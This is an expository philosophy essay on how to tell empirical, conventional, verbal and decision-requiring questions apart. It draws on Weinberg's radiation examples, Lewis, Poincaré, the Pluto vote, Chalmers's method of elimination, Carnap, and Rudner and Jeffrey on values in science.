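One of Weinberg's examples is whether a very low dose of radiation causes mutations in mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, which is one two-hundredth as much, should raise the rate by half of one per cent. The answer mattered because official bodies had accepted a yearly dose of about this size for some members of the public. Weinberg calculated that a direct experiment would need about 8 billion mice to detect the increase at the 95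 per cent confidence level. At the 60 per cent level it would need 195 million, but it would wrongly find an effect about 40 times in 100 even if the dose were harmless.

So many animals are needed because chance variation easily hides a small change in a rare event. The number rises with the square of the precision required, so detecting an effect one-thirtieth the size takes about 900 times as many animals. Weinberg's figure for a larger dose fits this ratio. If researchers gave the mice 30 times the dose, to imitate what a woman might receive over her child-bearing years, they would still need about 10 million mice and would then have to work out what the result meant for human beings.

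Researchers can get indirect evidence more easily. Weinberg mentions experiments suggesting that the effect of X-rays at low doses rises with the square of the dose. If so, the increase from 150 millirems would be 0.0025 per cent, one two-hundredth of the proportional estimate. He called this evidence suggestive rather than definitive because it still relied on extrapolating from high doses to low ones. Decades later, in *Using a Thought Experiment to Clarify a Radiobiological Controversy* (2001), Shrader-Frechette still found three major positions on how harm depends on dose, and offered a mathematical thought experiment to help choose between them. Even a vast experiment that found no effect could not prove the dose harmless, because the effect might be too small to detect.

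Very rare events raise the same difficulty. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by listing the ways components might fail and combining their failure rates. Weinberg puts the result at about one in ten million per reactor per year, and doubts it partly because nobody could prove that the list was complete. Checking the figure directly would mean running, say, 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then only one accident would be expected. Part of the problem was much easier. Experts agreed that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless other safeguards worked. They disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together.

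Weinberg also used his term for other kinds of question, not all of them empirical. One was which branches of science deserve the most money, which requires a decision about what is valuable. He also included predictions about individual people, such as President Kennedy's estimate of what the Soviet leader Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis. That question was empirical, and Khrushchev's actions would answer it, but Kennedy needed an estimate before acting himself.

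### Acting before the answer arrives

An empirical question may never get an answer, or may get one too late to be useful. Weinberg complained that in the bitter argument over low-level radiation, neither the critics John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin nor most of the nuclear scientists opposing them would say that the question was unresolvable. He thought the argument would have been far more sensible if they had admitted this at the start.

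People can also make an unanswered question matter less. By 1972, engineers could build reactors that emitted at most a hundredth of the radiation allowed under the original American standards. Nobody yet knew whether the original limit of 170 millirems a year was safe, but fewer people had to depend on the answer.

Small experiments at Idaho Falls had raised doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a reactor core from overheating, and other experts severely challenged those experiments. Weinberg thought more tests and analysis could clearly settle the matter. But the reactor licensing boards were already holding hearings, and he feared that political pressure would force an improper decision before the scientists had finished. More tests would show how well the cooling worked, but the boards would still have to decide how much evidence to demand before granting a licence.

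## Questions settled by convention, and disputes about words

Weinberg's imaginary experiment on mice would have tested a dose of 150 millirems. Whether that dose causes mutations is an empirical question, but no experiment could show that the millirem is the right size for a unit, because physicists adopted it by convention and could have adopted another.

A committee can adopt a unit of measurement by agreeing on it. But English speakers never met to agree that "mouse" would stand for mice, and other words serve speakers of other languages just as well. People can evidently adopt a rule without agreeing to it, and explaining how they do so helps to show which questions are settled by convention.

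### Conventions that nobody agreed on

The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that language rests on conventions. He argued that conventions are agreements, and that the first speakers would have needed a language in which to agree. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis answered him by describing conventions that require no agreement. He used game theory, which studies how people should act when the result also depends on what others do.

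Suppose two drivers meet every morning on a narrow road. Neither minds which side they use, as long as both keep to their left or both keep to their right. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) applies Lewis's simplest game to this case, giving each driver a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. In the table, the first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
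|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both drivers keep left, neither can do better by switching alone, and the same is true if both keep right. Game theorists call each of these combinations an *equilibrium*. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one to the other, so each driver has to guess what the other will do. But if they passed safely on the left yesterday, each has some reason to expect the other to keep left today, and therefore a reason to do the same. After a few weeks, keeping left has become their rule, even though they never discussed it.

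The full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes, requires more than an equilibrium. Everyone in the group must follow the rule, expect the others to follow it, and have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. If all but one of them follow it, everyone must want the last person to follow it too. There must also be an alternative, such as keeping right, that everyone would want the last person to follow if all the others followed it instead. All of this must be *common knowledge*, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis eventually allowed for occasional exceptions.

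The condition about an alternative separates conventions from other things that everybody does, such as eating and sleeping. But people may not know that an alternative exists. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Burge argued that its members still speak by convention, since they could have learned another language with about as much effort. If he is right, people can be mistaken about whether a question is conventional, and asking them how they regard their own rule will not always reveal the mistake.

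Some conventional questions depend on rules that Lewis's definition excludes. When everyone else drives at 60 km/h, a driver in a hurry may still gain by doing 70, so a speed limit needs police enforcement, unlike keeping left, which mostly does not. Anyone can still settle what the limit is by looking it up. A rule can also persist after most people stop following it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert gave the example of a circle of friends who still recognise a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although few of them send any. Lewis would have to say that the convention has gone, but a guest who asks what the custom is can still get a correct answer.

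Other critics say that being conventional is a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cailin O'Connor measures how arbitrary a practice is by how likely it was to emerge, and she expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional. Driving on the left and driving on the right are about equally good, but a society would be much less likely to settle on a forty-syllable word for "fire". These differences of degree make it hard to say how far an answer could have been different, but they matter less for classifying a question, which depends mainly on whether people have already adopted a rule that gives the answer.

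### Geometry inside a heated sphere

Lewis's drivers have no reason to choose left over right. In *Science and Hypothesis*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described the axioms of geometry as conventions that people have good reasons for choosing, even though the axioms look like plain facts about space.

For centuries mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's postulate that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on that line. In the early nineteenth century Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai showed that it does not follow from the other axioms. Lobachevsky assumed several such parallels and derived a consistent geometry. In it, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and the larger the triangle, the greater the shortfall. Some mathematicians therefore thought that measuring a big enough triangle might show which geometry was true.

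Poincaré replied with a thought experiment about a world inside a large sphere. The temperature is highest at the centre and falls to absolute zero at the surface, and at a distance r from the centre it is proportional to R² − r², where R is the sphere's radius. The length of every object is proportional to its temperature, whatever it is made of, and a moving object immediately takes on the temperature of its surroundings. A rod one metre long at the centre would therefore shrink to 75 centimetres halfway to the surface, 19 centimetres nine-tenths of the way there, and about 2 centimetres at ninety-nine hundredths.

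The inhabitants can't discover this with a ruler, because the ruler shrinks along with the rod. In our world they could compare a brass ruler with a wooden one, because the two expand differently, but Poincaré assumes that all materials expand and shrink in the same proportion. Their bodies shrink too, so their steps get shorter and shorter as they walk outwards. They never reach the surface, and they conclude that their world is infinite.

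Poincaré also supposed that light in this world bends along arcs of circles. According to Wilholt, if the inhabitants treated light rays as straight lines, as surveyors on Earth do, they would find that several lines through a point never meet a given line, and that the angles of a large triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. They would naturally teach Lobachevsky's geometry in school.

Suppose a physicist among them proposes that space is really Euclidean, but that cold shrinks every ruler and the surrounding medium bends light. Her theory makes exactly the same predictions as the one in the schoolbooks, because the differences in geometry and physics cancel out, so no measurement could favour either one.

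Poincaré concluded that experiments never test geometry by itself. Measuring the radius and circumference of a material circle tests the matter that the circle and ruler are made of. He thought that asking whether Euclid's geometry is true is like asking whether the metric system is true: "One geometry cannot be more true than another; it can only be more convenient."

Poincaré did not think the choice was arbitrary. A geometry has to be free of contradictions, and experience shows which one is easiest to use. Solid objects in our world keep their shape well enough to make Euclid's convenient. People who grew up in the heated sphere would probably prefer Lobachevsky's, but a visitor from our world would find it easier to keep Euclid's and correct for the temperature. Wilholt reports that he took a similar view of the principles of mechanics: "Conventions, yes; arbitrary, no".

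Poincaré was also confident that Euclidean geometry would always be the most convenient. But in 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity described gravity using a curved geometry, and physicists found this simpler than keeping Euclid's and adding forces that distort every ruler and clock. Philosophers including Hilary Putnam and Michael Friedman have since argued against the idea that geometry is conventional. Poincaré could reply that physicists had merely found a more convenient convention, so his failed forecast does not refute him, but it shows that new facts can give strong reason to choose one convention over another.

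Once the inhabitants of the sphere agree to count light rays as straight lines, they can measure the sum of a triangle's angles, just as officials can count road deaths once they adopt the thirty-day limit.

### The vote on Pluto

The International Astronomical Union settled by convention what counts as a planet in August 2006, when it voted on a definition at its meeting in Prague. Under that definition, a planet in the solar system orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto meets the first two conditions, but it shares its region with many other icy bodies, so the union called it a dwarf planet. An earlier draft of the definition would have given the solar system twelve planets, including Pluto, its moon Charon and the asteroid Ceres.

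The solar system officially has eight planets, and anyone can now look this up. Before astronomers voted on a definition of "planet" in August 2006, nobody could look up the number with much confidence. In 2005 astronomers had announced the discovery of Eris, which they believed to be larger than Pluto, and they had no rule for deciding whether to count it as a tenth planet. The question of whether Eris was a planet therefore required a decision in 2005, but was conventional by September 2006.

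The vote had no effect on Pluto itself, which still takes about 248 years to orbit the Sun. It also could not settle whether Eris was larger than Pluto. That was an empirical question that stayed open until 2015, when measurements from the New Horizons flyby showed that Pluto is slightly wider.

Even some questions about classification remained open. The 2006 definition covers only the solar system, and it gives no figure for how clear a planet's neighbourhood has to be, so a borderline case would require another decision. The vote also could not establish that the definition was good. Some planetary scientists know about the vote but think the union chose badly. They still call Pluto a planet because they think a world's geology matters more than what else is near its orbit.

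### When only the word is in dispute

Suppose a teacher says Pluto is not a planet and her father says it is. They agree about its size, shape and orbit, and about the result of the vote. They seem to disagree only about the word "planet", so this looks like a verbal dispute.

The argument about the man and the squirrel was verbal by Chalmers's definition, because it arose wholly from a disagreement about meaning. William James ended it by distinguishing two meanings of "go round". In one sense the man goes round the squirrel, because he is first to the north of it, then to the east, south and west. In the other sense he would have to be first in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. He doesn't go round it in that sense, because the squirrel keeps turning to face him.

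Chalmers considered and rejected two simpler definitions of a verbal dispute. One is that the parties define a word differently and would agree if each replaced the word with his own definition. But two people can have a verbal dispute over a word that neither can define. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, while accepting the naturalist Linnaeus's point that it has lungs and warm blood. The two men seem to differ only over whether "fish" should cover everything that looks and lives like a fish, although neither may have an exact definition.

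The other is that the parties are making different claims with the same sentence. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, repeats a counterexample from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people live on earth. A German speaking English denies it, because he thinks that "billion" means a million million, as "Billion" does in German. He intends to use the English word as English speakers do, so he has denied what the American said, and he is wrong. Yet they may agree about how many people there are. Chalmers's definition correctly counts the dispute as verbal, because it arises from the German's mistake about a word.

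Cohnitz objects that this definition requires speakers to have beliefs about what their words mean, though young children use many words competently before they seem able to think about meaning. Chalmers had anticipated a similar problem and offered a looser version that avoids it, on which a dispute over a sentence is verbal if reasonable parties would agree about the sentence once they agreed on the meaning of some term in it. He treats this as a rule of thumb because it has exceptions. For instance, two people who settled the meaning of a word might become friendlier and then give way to each other on a question of fact.

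A dispute can also be partly verbal. The German might both misunderstand "billion" and believe an outdated census. Correcting his English would then remove only part of the disagreement.

### Taking the word away

It is often hard to tell what people mean by a word, and they may not know themselves. Chalmers therefore recommends the *method of elimination*, a test that does not require anyone to define the disputed word. The parties stop using the word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they cannot, the dispute was probably verbal.

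In the trial of Milo, using the method would mean avoiding the word "murder". The two sides could still argue about whether Milo had planned to kill Clodius, so their dispute was not just about a word. The teacher and her father have less to argue about without the word "planet". They might still disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but that disagreement matters to their argument about Pluto only because it affects what "planet" ought to mean. Chalmers excludes disagreements of this sort, because otherwise almost every verbal dispute would count as partly substantial. He thinks the astronomers' own dispute was best understood as a debate about how they should use "planet", given its role in science and the wider culture.

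When the argument is about what something is, Chalmers uses a variant called the *subscript gambit*. The parties replace the disputed word with two new ones, one for each side's definition, and then see whether they disagree about anything they can say with the new words.

Two magistrates are sentencing a young man for stealing a coat. Both believe that his genes, upbringing and circumstances made the theft inevitable. The first says he acted freely, and the second says he did not. The first defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, while the second defines it as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They agree to drop the word "freedom" and call these abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂.

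They find that they agree about the thief. He had freedom₁, because he wanted the coat and nobody forced him to take it, but he lacked freedom₂, because the causes of his choice go back to before he was born. They may have been arguing about more than that, so they consider another sentence: "Someone with freedom₁ but not freedom₂ can deserve punishment." If they agree about that too, and about everything else that either of them thought depended on freedom, their dispute was verbal.

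Suppose instead that the first accepts the sentence and the second rejects it. Their disagreement is now clearer, but they may also mean different things by "deserve", so they repeat the procedure. The first magistrate explains that people deserve punishment₁ if punishing them would help to prevent thefts. The second says that people deserve punishment₂ only if it would be right to make them suffer even when this prevented nothing. Perhaps both favour a fine to deter other thieves and neither wants the young man to suffer for its own sake, in which case they agreed all along. But if the first magistrate, on reflection, also believes that thieves ought to suffer whether or not it does any good, the two have a real moral disagreement.

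Disputes about free will may divide in the same way. Chalmers suggests that the philosophers J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may have differed about free will mainly in how they used words, while P. F. Strawson and his son Galen may really have disagreed about moral responsibility.

Chalmers argues that once the magistrates agree about everything else, the question of which ability is *really* freedom can only be about how people use the word or think about freedom, which a linguist or a psychologist could investigate. He imagines a prize that will be paid only if the man goes round the squirrel. The judges could still decide whether to award it by finding out how people use "go round". He contrasts this with a dispute about the exact position of one particle. That dispute would normally be just as pointless, but if the course of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on the particle's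 position, studying how people use words wouldn't help.

Splitting the word at the start can also be premature. Cohnitz discusses Jeffrey Goodman's objection that people sometimes argue about free will precisely because they want to know what the term means, so agreeing on a definition first would defeat the purpose. Cohnitz answers that a person's stated definition of a word can differ from how they use it. One person might say that "bachelor" means any man, and another that it means any unmarried person. If they tried the word on a husband and an unmarried woman, they might discover that both had only ever used it for unmarried men. So it is worth trying a word on a few examples before replacing it.

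### Bedrock

The magistrates could repeat the procedure with the word "ought". The first would say that thieves ought₁ to suffer and the second would say what they ought₂ to do, with each subscript marking one side's theory of right and wrong. The magistrates could then agree about every sentence containing these words and still feel that they disagreed about how to treat the thief, but they would have no words left to express that disagreement.

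Chalmers thinks the parties to a moral dispute may lack the words to restate it, so he does not infer that the dispute is verbal. If a language had only one moral word, such as "good", its speakers could not describe a moral disagreement without using it, but this would not show that they never disagreed about morality. Chalmers calls a dispute *bedrock* if it is substantive and nobody can restate it in more basic terms.

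Another of his examples is whether mice are conscious. Two people who gave up the word "conscious" might go on arguing about whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but these phrases mean much the same, so the argument would be no clearer. If they gave up those phrases too, they might agree about everything mice do and everything in mouse brains, and still disagree.

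Someone could defend a pointless argument by calling it bedrock, but Chalmers thinks this is rarely justified. Two people who agree about everything else they can say about a vehicle, but not about whether it is a car, are obviously arguing about the word. Chalmers has no reliable way to recognise bedrock, however. If people keep using a notion to explain others and nobody can explain the notion itself, that is some evidence that it is bedrock, though perhaps nobody has found the right explanation yet. Daniel Dennett, for example, holds that once we know how a creature tells things apart, reports on its own states and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Chalmers disagrees, and their disagreement is partly about whether "conscious" is a bedrock term.

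Another possible view is that there is no bedrock, only a web of connected words in which people can stop wherever they like. Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument against this view. Even if it is true, the method of elimination would still be useful, because it would lead people from obscure sentences to clearer ones.

Bedrock disputes are hard to classify. Suppose two people agree about everything observable in mice but disagree about whether mice are conscious. Neither can name a further observation that would favour one answer, so for them the question is not empirical. No adopted rule answers it either. But they may not be free to choose an answer, because there may be a fact about whether mice are conscious, and they could then choose wrongly.

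### Talking past each other at the deepest level

Cohnitz thinks the idea of bedrock excuses philosophers too easily. Their disputes are usually about very basic notions, so they will often have no other words for stating their disagreement, and Chalmers's method will then fail to expose any confusion between them.

Cohnitz illustrates this with an example that Chalmers had used elsewhere. A human and a Martian look at two apples on an otherwise bare table. The human counts two objects. The Martian counts three, because Martians regard any two things, taken together, as a further thing. They seem able to resolve this by agreeing that there are two human-objects and three Martian-objects. But the human may still insist that the third Martian-object does not really exist, while the Martian insists that it does. If each has a basic notion of existence that the other cannot acquire, new words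 will not help them. The method would then classify their dispute as substantial, but Cohnitz believes that they are still talking past each other.

Cohnitz calls this a *deep conceptual disagreement*. It arises because the parties mean different things, but they cannot draw the distinction that would end it. In a *shallow* disagreement, they can draw that distinction. He reserves "merely verbal" for disputes that come from shallow disagreements.

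Chalmers had already given part of a reply by arguing that people can share a basic concept even if they apply it very differently. One community might believe that only human beings are conscious and another that flies are too, without meaning different things by "conscious". If so, the fact that humans and Martians count differently does not show that they have different notions of existence. Cohnitz accepts that his own definitions don't reveal which disputes are deep conceptual disagreements, and that finding out would take independent evidence. So when two people run out of words for restating their dispute, the method has failed to show that the dispute is verbal, but it has not shown that the dispute is substantial.

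In *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, Herman Cappelen finds the method of elimination helpful but denies that it amounts to an account of conceptual engineering, the deliberate improvement of concepts. One reason is that it includes no theory of topics. The magistrates began by arguing about freedom and ended by arguing about suffering, and without such a theory it is unclear whether they had changed the subject. Cappelen's second reason is that the method assumes people control what their words mean. Many philosophers think meaning depends partly on other speakers and on a word's history, which no two people can change by announcing a definition.

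The first of these objections is less serious if the aim is only to find out whether a dispute is verbal. Chalmers's rough test is that a new sentence belongs to the old dispute if agreeing that it is true would lead reasonable parties to agree that the old sentence is true, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to agree that the old one is false. The magistrates can apply this test without a general theory of when two conversations are about the same thing.

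They also need very little control over language, since the subscripted words have to work only for the two of them, for an afternoon. Chalmers himself remarks that terms introduced by definition quickly acquire meanings beyond those definitions. The objection has more force against changing a public word. The International Astronomical Union could decide how its own publications would use "planet", but it could not make everyone else follow.

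### Quine's objection to drawing a line

Chalmers's critics mostly accept that some disputes are about words and others about the world. Quine questioned whether there is a sharp line between truths that hold by convention and those that hold because of the facts. In a passage that Lewis quotes, Quine called our inherited beliefs "a pale grey lore, black with fact and white with convention".

One of Quine's arguments concerns how science changes. Poincaré had treated Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration as a definition of force, which no future experiment could refute. According to Wilholt, Poincaré thought scientists could protect a law in this way. If astronomers found that the stars did not quite obey Newton's law of gravitation, they could keep the law as a definition of gravitation and conclude that some other force was also acting on the stars. Poincaré accepted that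 a principle would become useless if it needed too much of this protection.

Quine went further and denied that a statement keeps any special status just because it began as a definition. He wrote that being conventional is "a passing trait" of statements at the moving front of science. Putnam's example is the formula for kinetic energy, half the mass times the square of the velocity. It began as a definition in Newton's physics but is false in Einstein's, and physicists gave it up for the same sorts of reasons they give up any other claim.

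Quine had other arguments against philosophers who held that logic is true by convention. There are infinitely many logical truths, but people can lay down only finitely many rules, so they would need logic to work out what their rules implied. Logic therefore cannot have come from the rules. He also saw no reason to credit convention with the truth of "Everything is identical to itself". Convention explains why those words mean what they do, but given what they mean, the sentence may be true simply because everything is identical to itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these arguments made philosophers much warier of explaining truths by convention, although some still defend the idea.

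Lewis's account answered Quine's complaint that there can be no convention without an agreement, but it did not restore the sharp line. Lewis concluded that convention was not the key to that line and relied instead on possible worlds (complete ways things might have been). According to Rescorla (2024), in *Notes to Convention*, Quine replied that appealing to possible worlds did not escape the "intensional circle", his name for a group of notions, such as meaning and necessity, that philosophers explain only in terms of one another.

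Despite Quine's argument, we can still settle a question about a speed limit by looking it up. Astronomers may have had factual reasons for adopting their definition of a planet, and may find factual reasons to drop it, but until they do, the definition settles what counts as a planet. They might well vote again if they learned that hardly any bodies clear their orbits in the way they had supposed. But Quine's argument is a reason for caution about questions inside a developing science. A dispute about kinetic energy could have been conventional in 1850 and empirical by 1910, even if people were arguing about the same sentence.

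Chalmers tries to recover something like the old distinction by examining disputes. A sentence such as "Vixens are female foxes" could count as true by virtue of meaning if every dispute about it involving a competent speaker would be verbal. But he concedes that there may be no such sentences, because a competent English speaker might reject even this one on unusual theoretical grounds.

He therefore proposes a weaker notion, *translucency*. A sentence is translucent relative to a set of other sentences if two competent speakers who really agreed about the whole set could disagree about the sentence only verbally. "That is a car" is translucent relative to everything people can say about the vehicle without using "car" or a word like it. This can be so even if nobody can define "car", and even if later evidence leads people to revise what they say about the vehicle.

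Quine's arguments have little force against this line, because it does not require any sentence to be true by convention. Chalmers notes that even followers of Quine often use something like translucency in their own work. But translucency is only as clear as the idea of a verbal dispute, which Chalmers explains partly by examples and partly by what he calls the distinctive pointlessness of such disputes. Someone who saw nothing pointless in arguing about whether Pluto is a planet, after agreeing about everything else, would have no reason to accept the notion. Chalmers suspects that an argument about whether translucency restores the old distinction might itself be verbal.

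## Questions that need a decision

Chalmers's method can show two people that they disagree only about a word, but it doesn't settle which meaning they should use from now on, so they have to choose one. Some choices, such as the size of a unit of length, make very little difference, but others, such as whether to evacuate a village, may determine whether people live or die.

### Paths that meet again and paths that fork

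The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) that science contains decisions, which are neither true nor false, as well as statements. He calls some of these decisions conventions, which are choices between equivalent systems. For example, one surveyor can describe a field in metres and another in feet, and each can convert the other's figures. Other decisions, which he calls *volitional bifurcations*, lead to systems that are not equivalent.

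His main example of a bifurcation is the purpose of science. Suppose a man says he studies science for pleasure. We can tell him that most people would call this the aim of play, which is a true statement about how people use words, but we can't tell him that his aim is false. His aim also isn't equivalent to the usual one, because someone who wants to predict the future will give up a delightful theory if its predictions fail.

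Whether a question is conventional or decision-requiring depends on whether anybody has chosen yet. Reichenbach's distinction is a different one, and the two combine as follows.

| | Nobody has chosen yet | Somebody has already chosen |
|---|---|---|
| **The options are equivalent** | What to call a new street | How many metres make a kilometre |
| **The options lead to different results** | Whether to evacuate the village tonight | What the speed limit is on this road |

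The questions in the first column need a decision, and those in the second are conventional. A speed limit is a convention in this report's sense but not in Reichenbach's, because more people die on the road under some limits than others.

Reichenbach says of the man who does science for fun that "everybody has the right to do what he wants". Kamlah (2013), whose chapter takes this remark as its title, finds the same emphasis on free choice in nearly every part of Reichenbach's philosophy and traces it to Reichenbach's student days in the German youth movement. The remark suits a man choosing a hobby better than a council deciding for a village, because the council's decision may cause people who had no part in it to drown.

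Even a free choice can force further choices, which Reichenbach calls its *entailed decisions*. Someone who decides to measure in feet and inches, for example, has to give up the decimal rules for addition, because 5 feet 8 inches plus 4 feet 7 inches makes 10 feet 3 inches. Likewise, physicists who insist on Euclid's geometry may have to accept forces that distort all bodies equally, much as the cold does in Poincaré's sphere.

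Reichenbach thought some followers of Poincaré had overlooked the connections between decisions and so exaggerated how much of knowledge is arbitrary. He suggested that an adviser could list the possible decisions, with everything each one entails, and leave the choice to the reader. A claim of the form "If you choose this, you must also accept that" is true or false regardless of what anyone wants.

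Listing what each decision commits people to can sometimes end an argument. Suppose two councillors disagree about whether a junction's crash record should include injured cyclists, but both have already decided that the record should show how many people get hurt there. That decision commits them to including the cyclists. Reichenbach thought that many quarrels about decisions continue only because nobody has noticed that one decision follows from another.

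### Choosing a language

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Rudolf Carnap (1950) applied a similar idea to some of the oldest questions in philosophy. He calls a way of speaking about some kind of thing, together with the rules for using it, a *framework*. People who accept a framework can ask *internal* questions, which they answer by its rules. For example, they look to find out whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, and do some arithmetic to find out whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred.

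Philosophers also ask *external* questions, such as whether physical things or numbers are real. Realists and idealists have argued about physical things for centuries. Carnap thought they could never settle the question, because calling something real in the scientific sense means that it fits into the framework, and this makes no sense for the framework itself. He concluded that the only real question was the practical one of whether to use the framework's language. In his view, accepting a framework is neither true nor false, but only "more or less expedient, fruitful, conducive to the aim" of the language.

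Facts can still bear on such a choice. Physicists usually give the position of a point by three real numbers. Every measurement yields a rational number, which can be written as a fraction, so no measurement could conflict with a physics that used only rational numbers. Physicists keep the other real numbers for convenience, because they would have to give up ordinary geometry without them. For example, the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, which is not a fraction. Experience has more influence on the choice of three coordinates rather than four. Carnap imagined a séance at which a ball moves out of a sealed box. He thought that if investigators confirmed this beyond reasonable doubt, it might be advisable to use a fourth coordinate.

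Carnap also proposed testing whether both sides of a dispute can name evidence that they would both regard as relevant. He could think of none for the dispute between philosophers who say that numbers really exist and those who deny it, so he felt compelled to treat it as a "pseudo-question" until they named some. This resembles the test for an empirical question, but Carnap also suspects that a question which fails it is really practical. That seems too quick, because few people would think they could settle whether mice are conscious by choosing a convenient way of talking.

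Quine rejected the division between the two kinds of question. In a passage that Rudner quotes in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he agrees that people choose a framework for its convenience, but only if the same is said of every scientific hypothesis. In his view, experience tests science as a whole, and a claim about numbers differs from a claim about paper only in being further from observation. Most philosophers came to think that Quine had refuted Carnap, but *Carnap's internal and external questions* (Bird 2003) argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. A difference of degree is often enough for sorting disputes. For example, a physicist can look for the paper on the desk, but she will not find out whether to use √2 by measuring more squares.

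### Arguing over a word to decide what to do

Carnap thought that philosophers often mistook practical questions for theoretical ones. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell describe something similar in everyday arguments and call it *metalinguistic negotiation*. Two people use a word in different senses, and by using it each tries to get the other to adopt his or her sense.

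One of their examples, from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, is an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Suppose both presenters know that Secretariat won the 1973 Belmont Stakes by 31 lengths, and agree about everything else he did. One presenter uses "athlete" only for human beings. The German speaker might drop the matter after learning what "billion" means in English, but the other presenter would probably keep arguing even if her colleague explained how he uses "athlete". She would say that he should include horses, because people should admire great physical feats whoever performs them. They are arguing about whom to honour, and the word matters to them because people honour athletes.

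The presenters could stop using the word "athlete" and argue directly about whether a horse belongs on a list of sporting heroes. In Hermogenes's example of the thief, the court couldn't set the disputed word aside, because its decision about what to call him also determined whether he would live.

People who argue like this often insist that they are talking about athletes or robbery, not words. Plunkett and Sundell answer that people can take part in a metalinguistic negotiation without realising it. This is plausible, but it makes the diagnosis hard to check. Asking what would make a speaker withdraw the claim helps. Suppose a woman says that a certain interrogation method is torture. If she would withdraw the claim after reading the statute's definition, her question was conventional. If she would reply that the statute should have included the method, she is arguing about what the law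 ought to forbid.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described words over which such arguments never end. One of his examples is "democracy", which nearly everyone uses as praise. Democracy has several parts, and people rank them differently. Some care most about whether a majority can remove the government, some about whether every citizen has an equal chance of holding office, and others about how much ordinary people take part in politics. Each side knows that the others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

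Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary sport in which each team bowls in its own style. Nobody keeps score or appoints judges, and the supporters of each team call it "the champions" because they think its style is the best way to play. A wavering supporter may reasonably switch sides in response to new arguments, even though no general principle could prove to everyone that one team is best.

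Gallie argued that the supporters of different teams are not just using "champions" in different senses, because people who contest a concept all look back to the same original example and claim to be continuing it. For democracy, the example is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. His argument works only if the parties do share an example. If two people admire entirely different traditions and each calls their own "democracy", they may have only the word in common.

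A decision does not end this kind of argument. The members of a tennis club can decide that a two-thirds majority may remove the chairman, and afterwards anyone can look up the rule. But the members can still argue about whether the rule is democratic.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether a drug contains a lethal amount of poison is an empirical question. But no test makes the answer certain, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to sell the drug. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make such decisions whenever they accept a hypothesis.

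He argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Since evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is a value judgement. We should demand much better evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

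People had already pointed out that scientists make value judgements when they choose which problems to study, but opponents could answer that these choices come before the scientific work begins. Rudner claimed that a value judgement is part of the reasoning itself. For instance, when there is no effect, researchers who use the common 5 per cent significance level will still find one about one time in twenty. Rudner quotes a textbook's admission that there is "nothing sacred" about this figure. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

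In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) drew the opposite conclusion from the same argument. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires weighing the possible mistakes, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because they can't know what consequences the mistakes will have.

Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants the vaccine for children, and a vet wants it for pet monkeys. The evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If the laboratory announces only that the vaccine is safe, or that it isn't, it will give one of them the wrong advice. Applying the strictest standard to everybody would not help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. The problem is worse for a law of physics, because people use it for many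 purposes. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to report the probability that the vaccine is safe, and let the doctor and the vet each decide whether to use it.

Rudner had foreseen this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95 per cent, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that the scientist need not accept that hypothesis either. This seems right as far as it goes, since a person can be fairly confident that it will rain without settling exactly how confident she is. But Jeffrey admitted that there was no satisfactory theory of how to calculate such probabilities, and that his account did not resemble ordinary science. Electrodynamics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability. Jeffrey thought these difficulties might defeat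 his own view, but that Rudner's would still fail.

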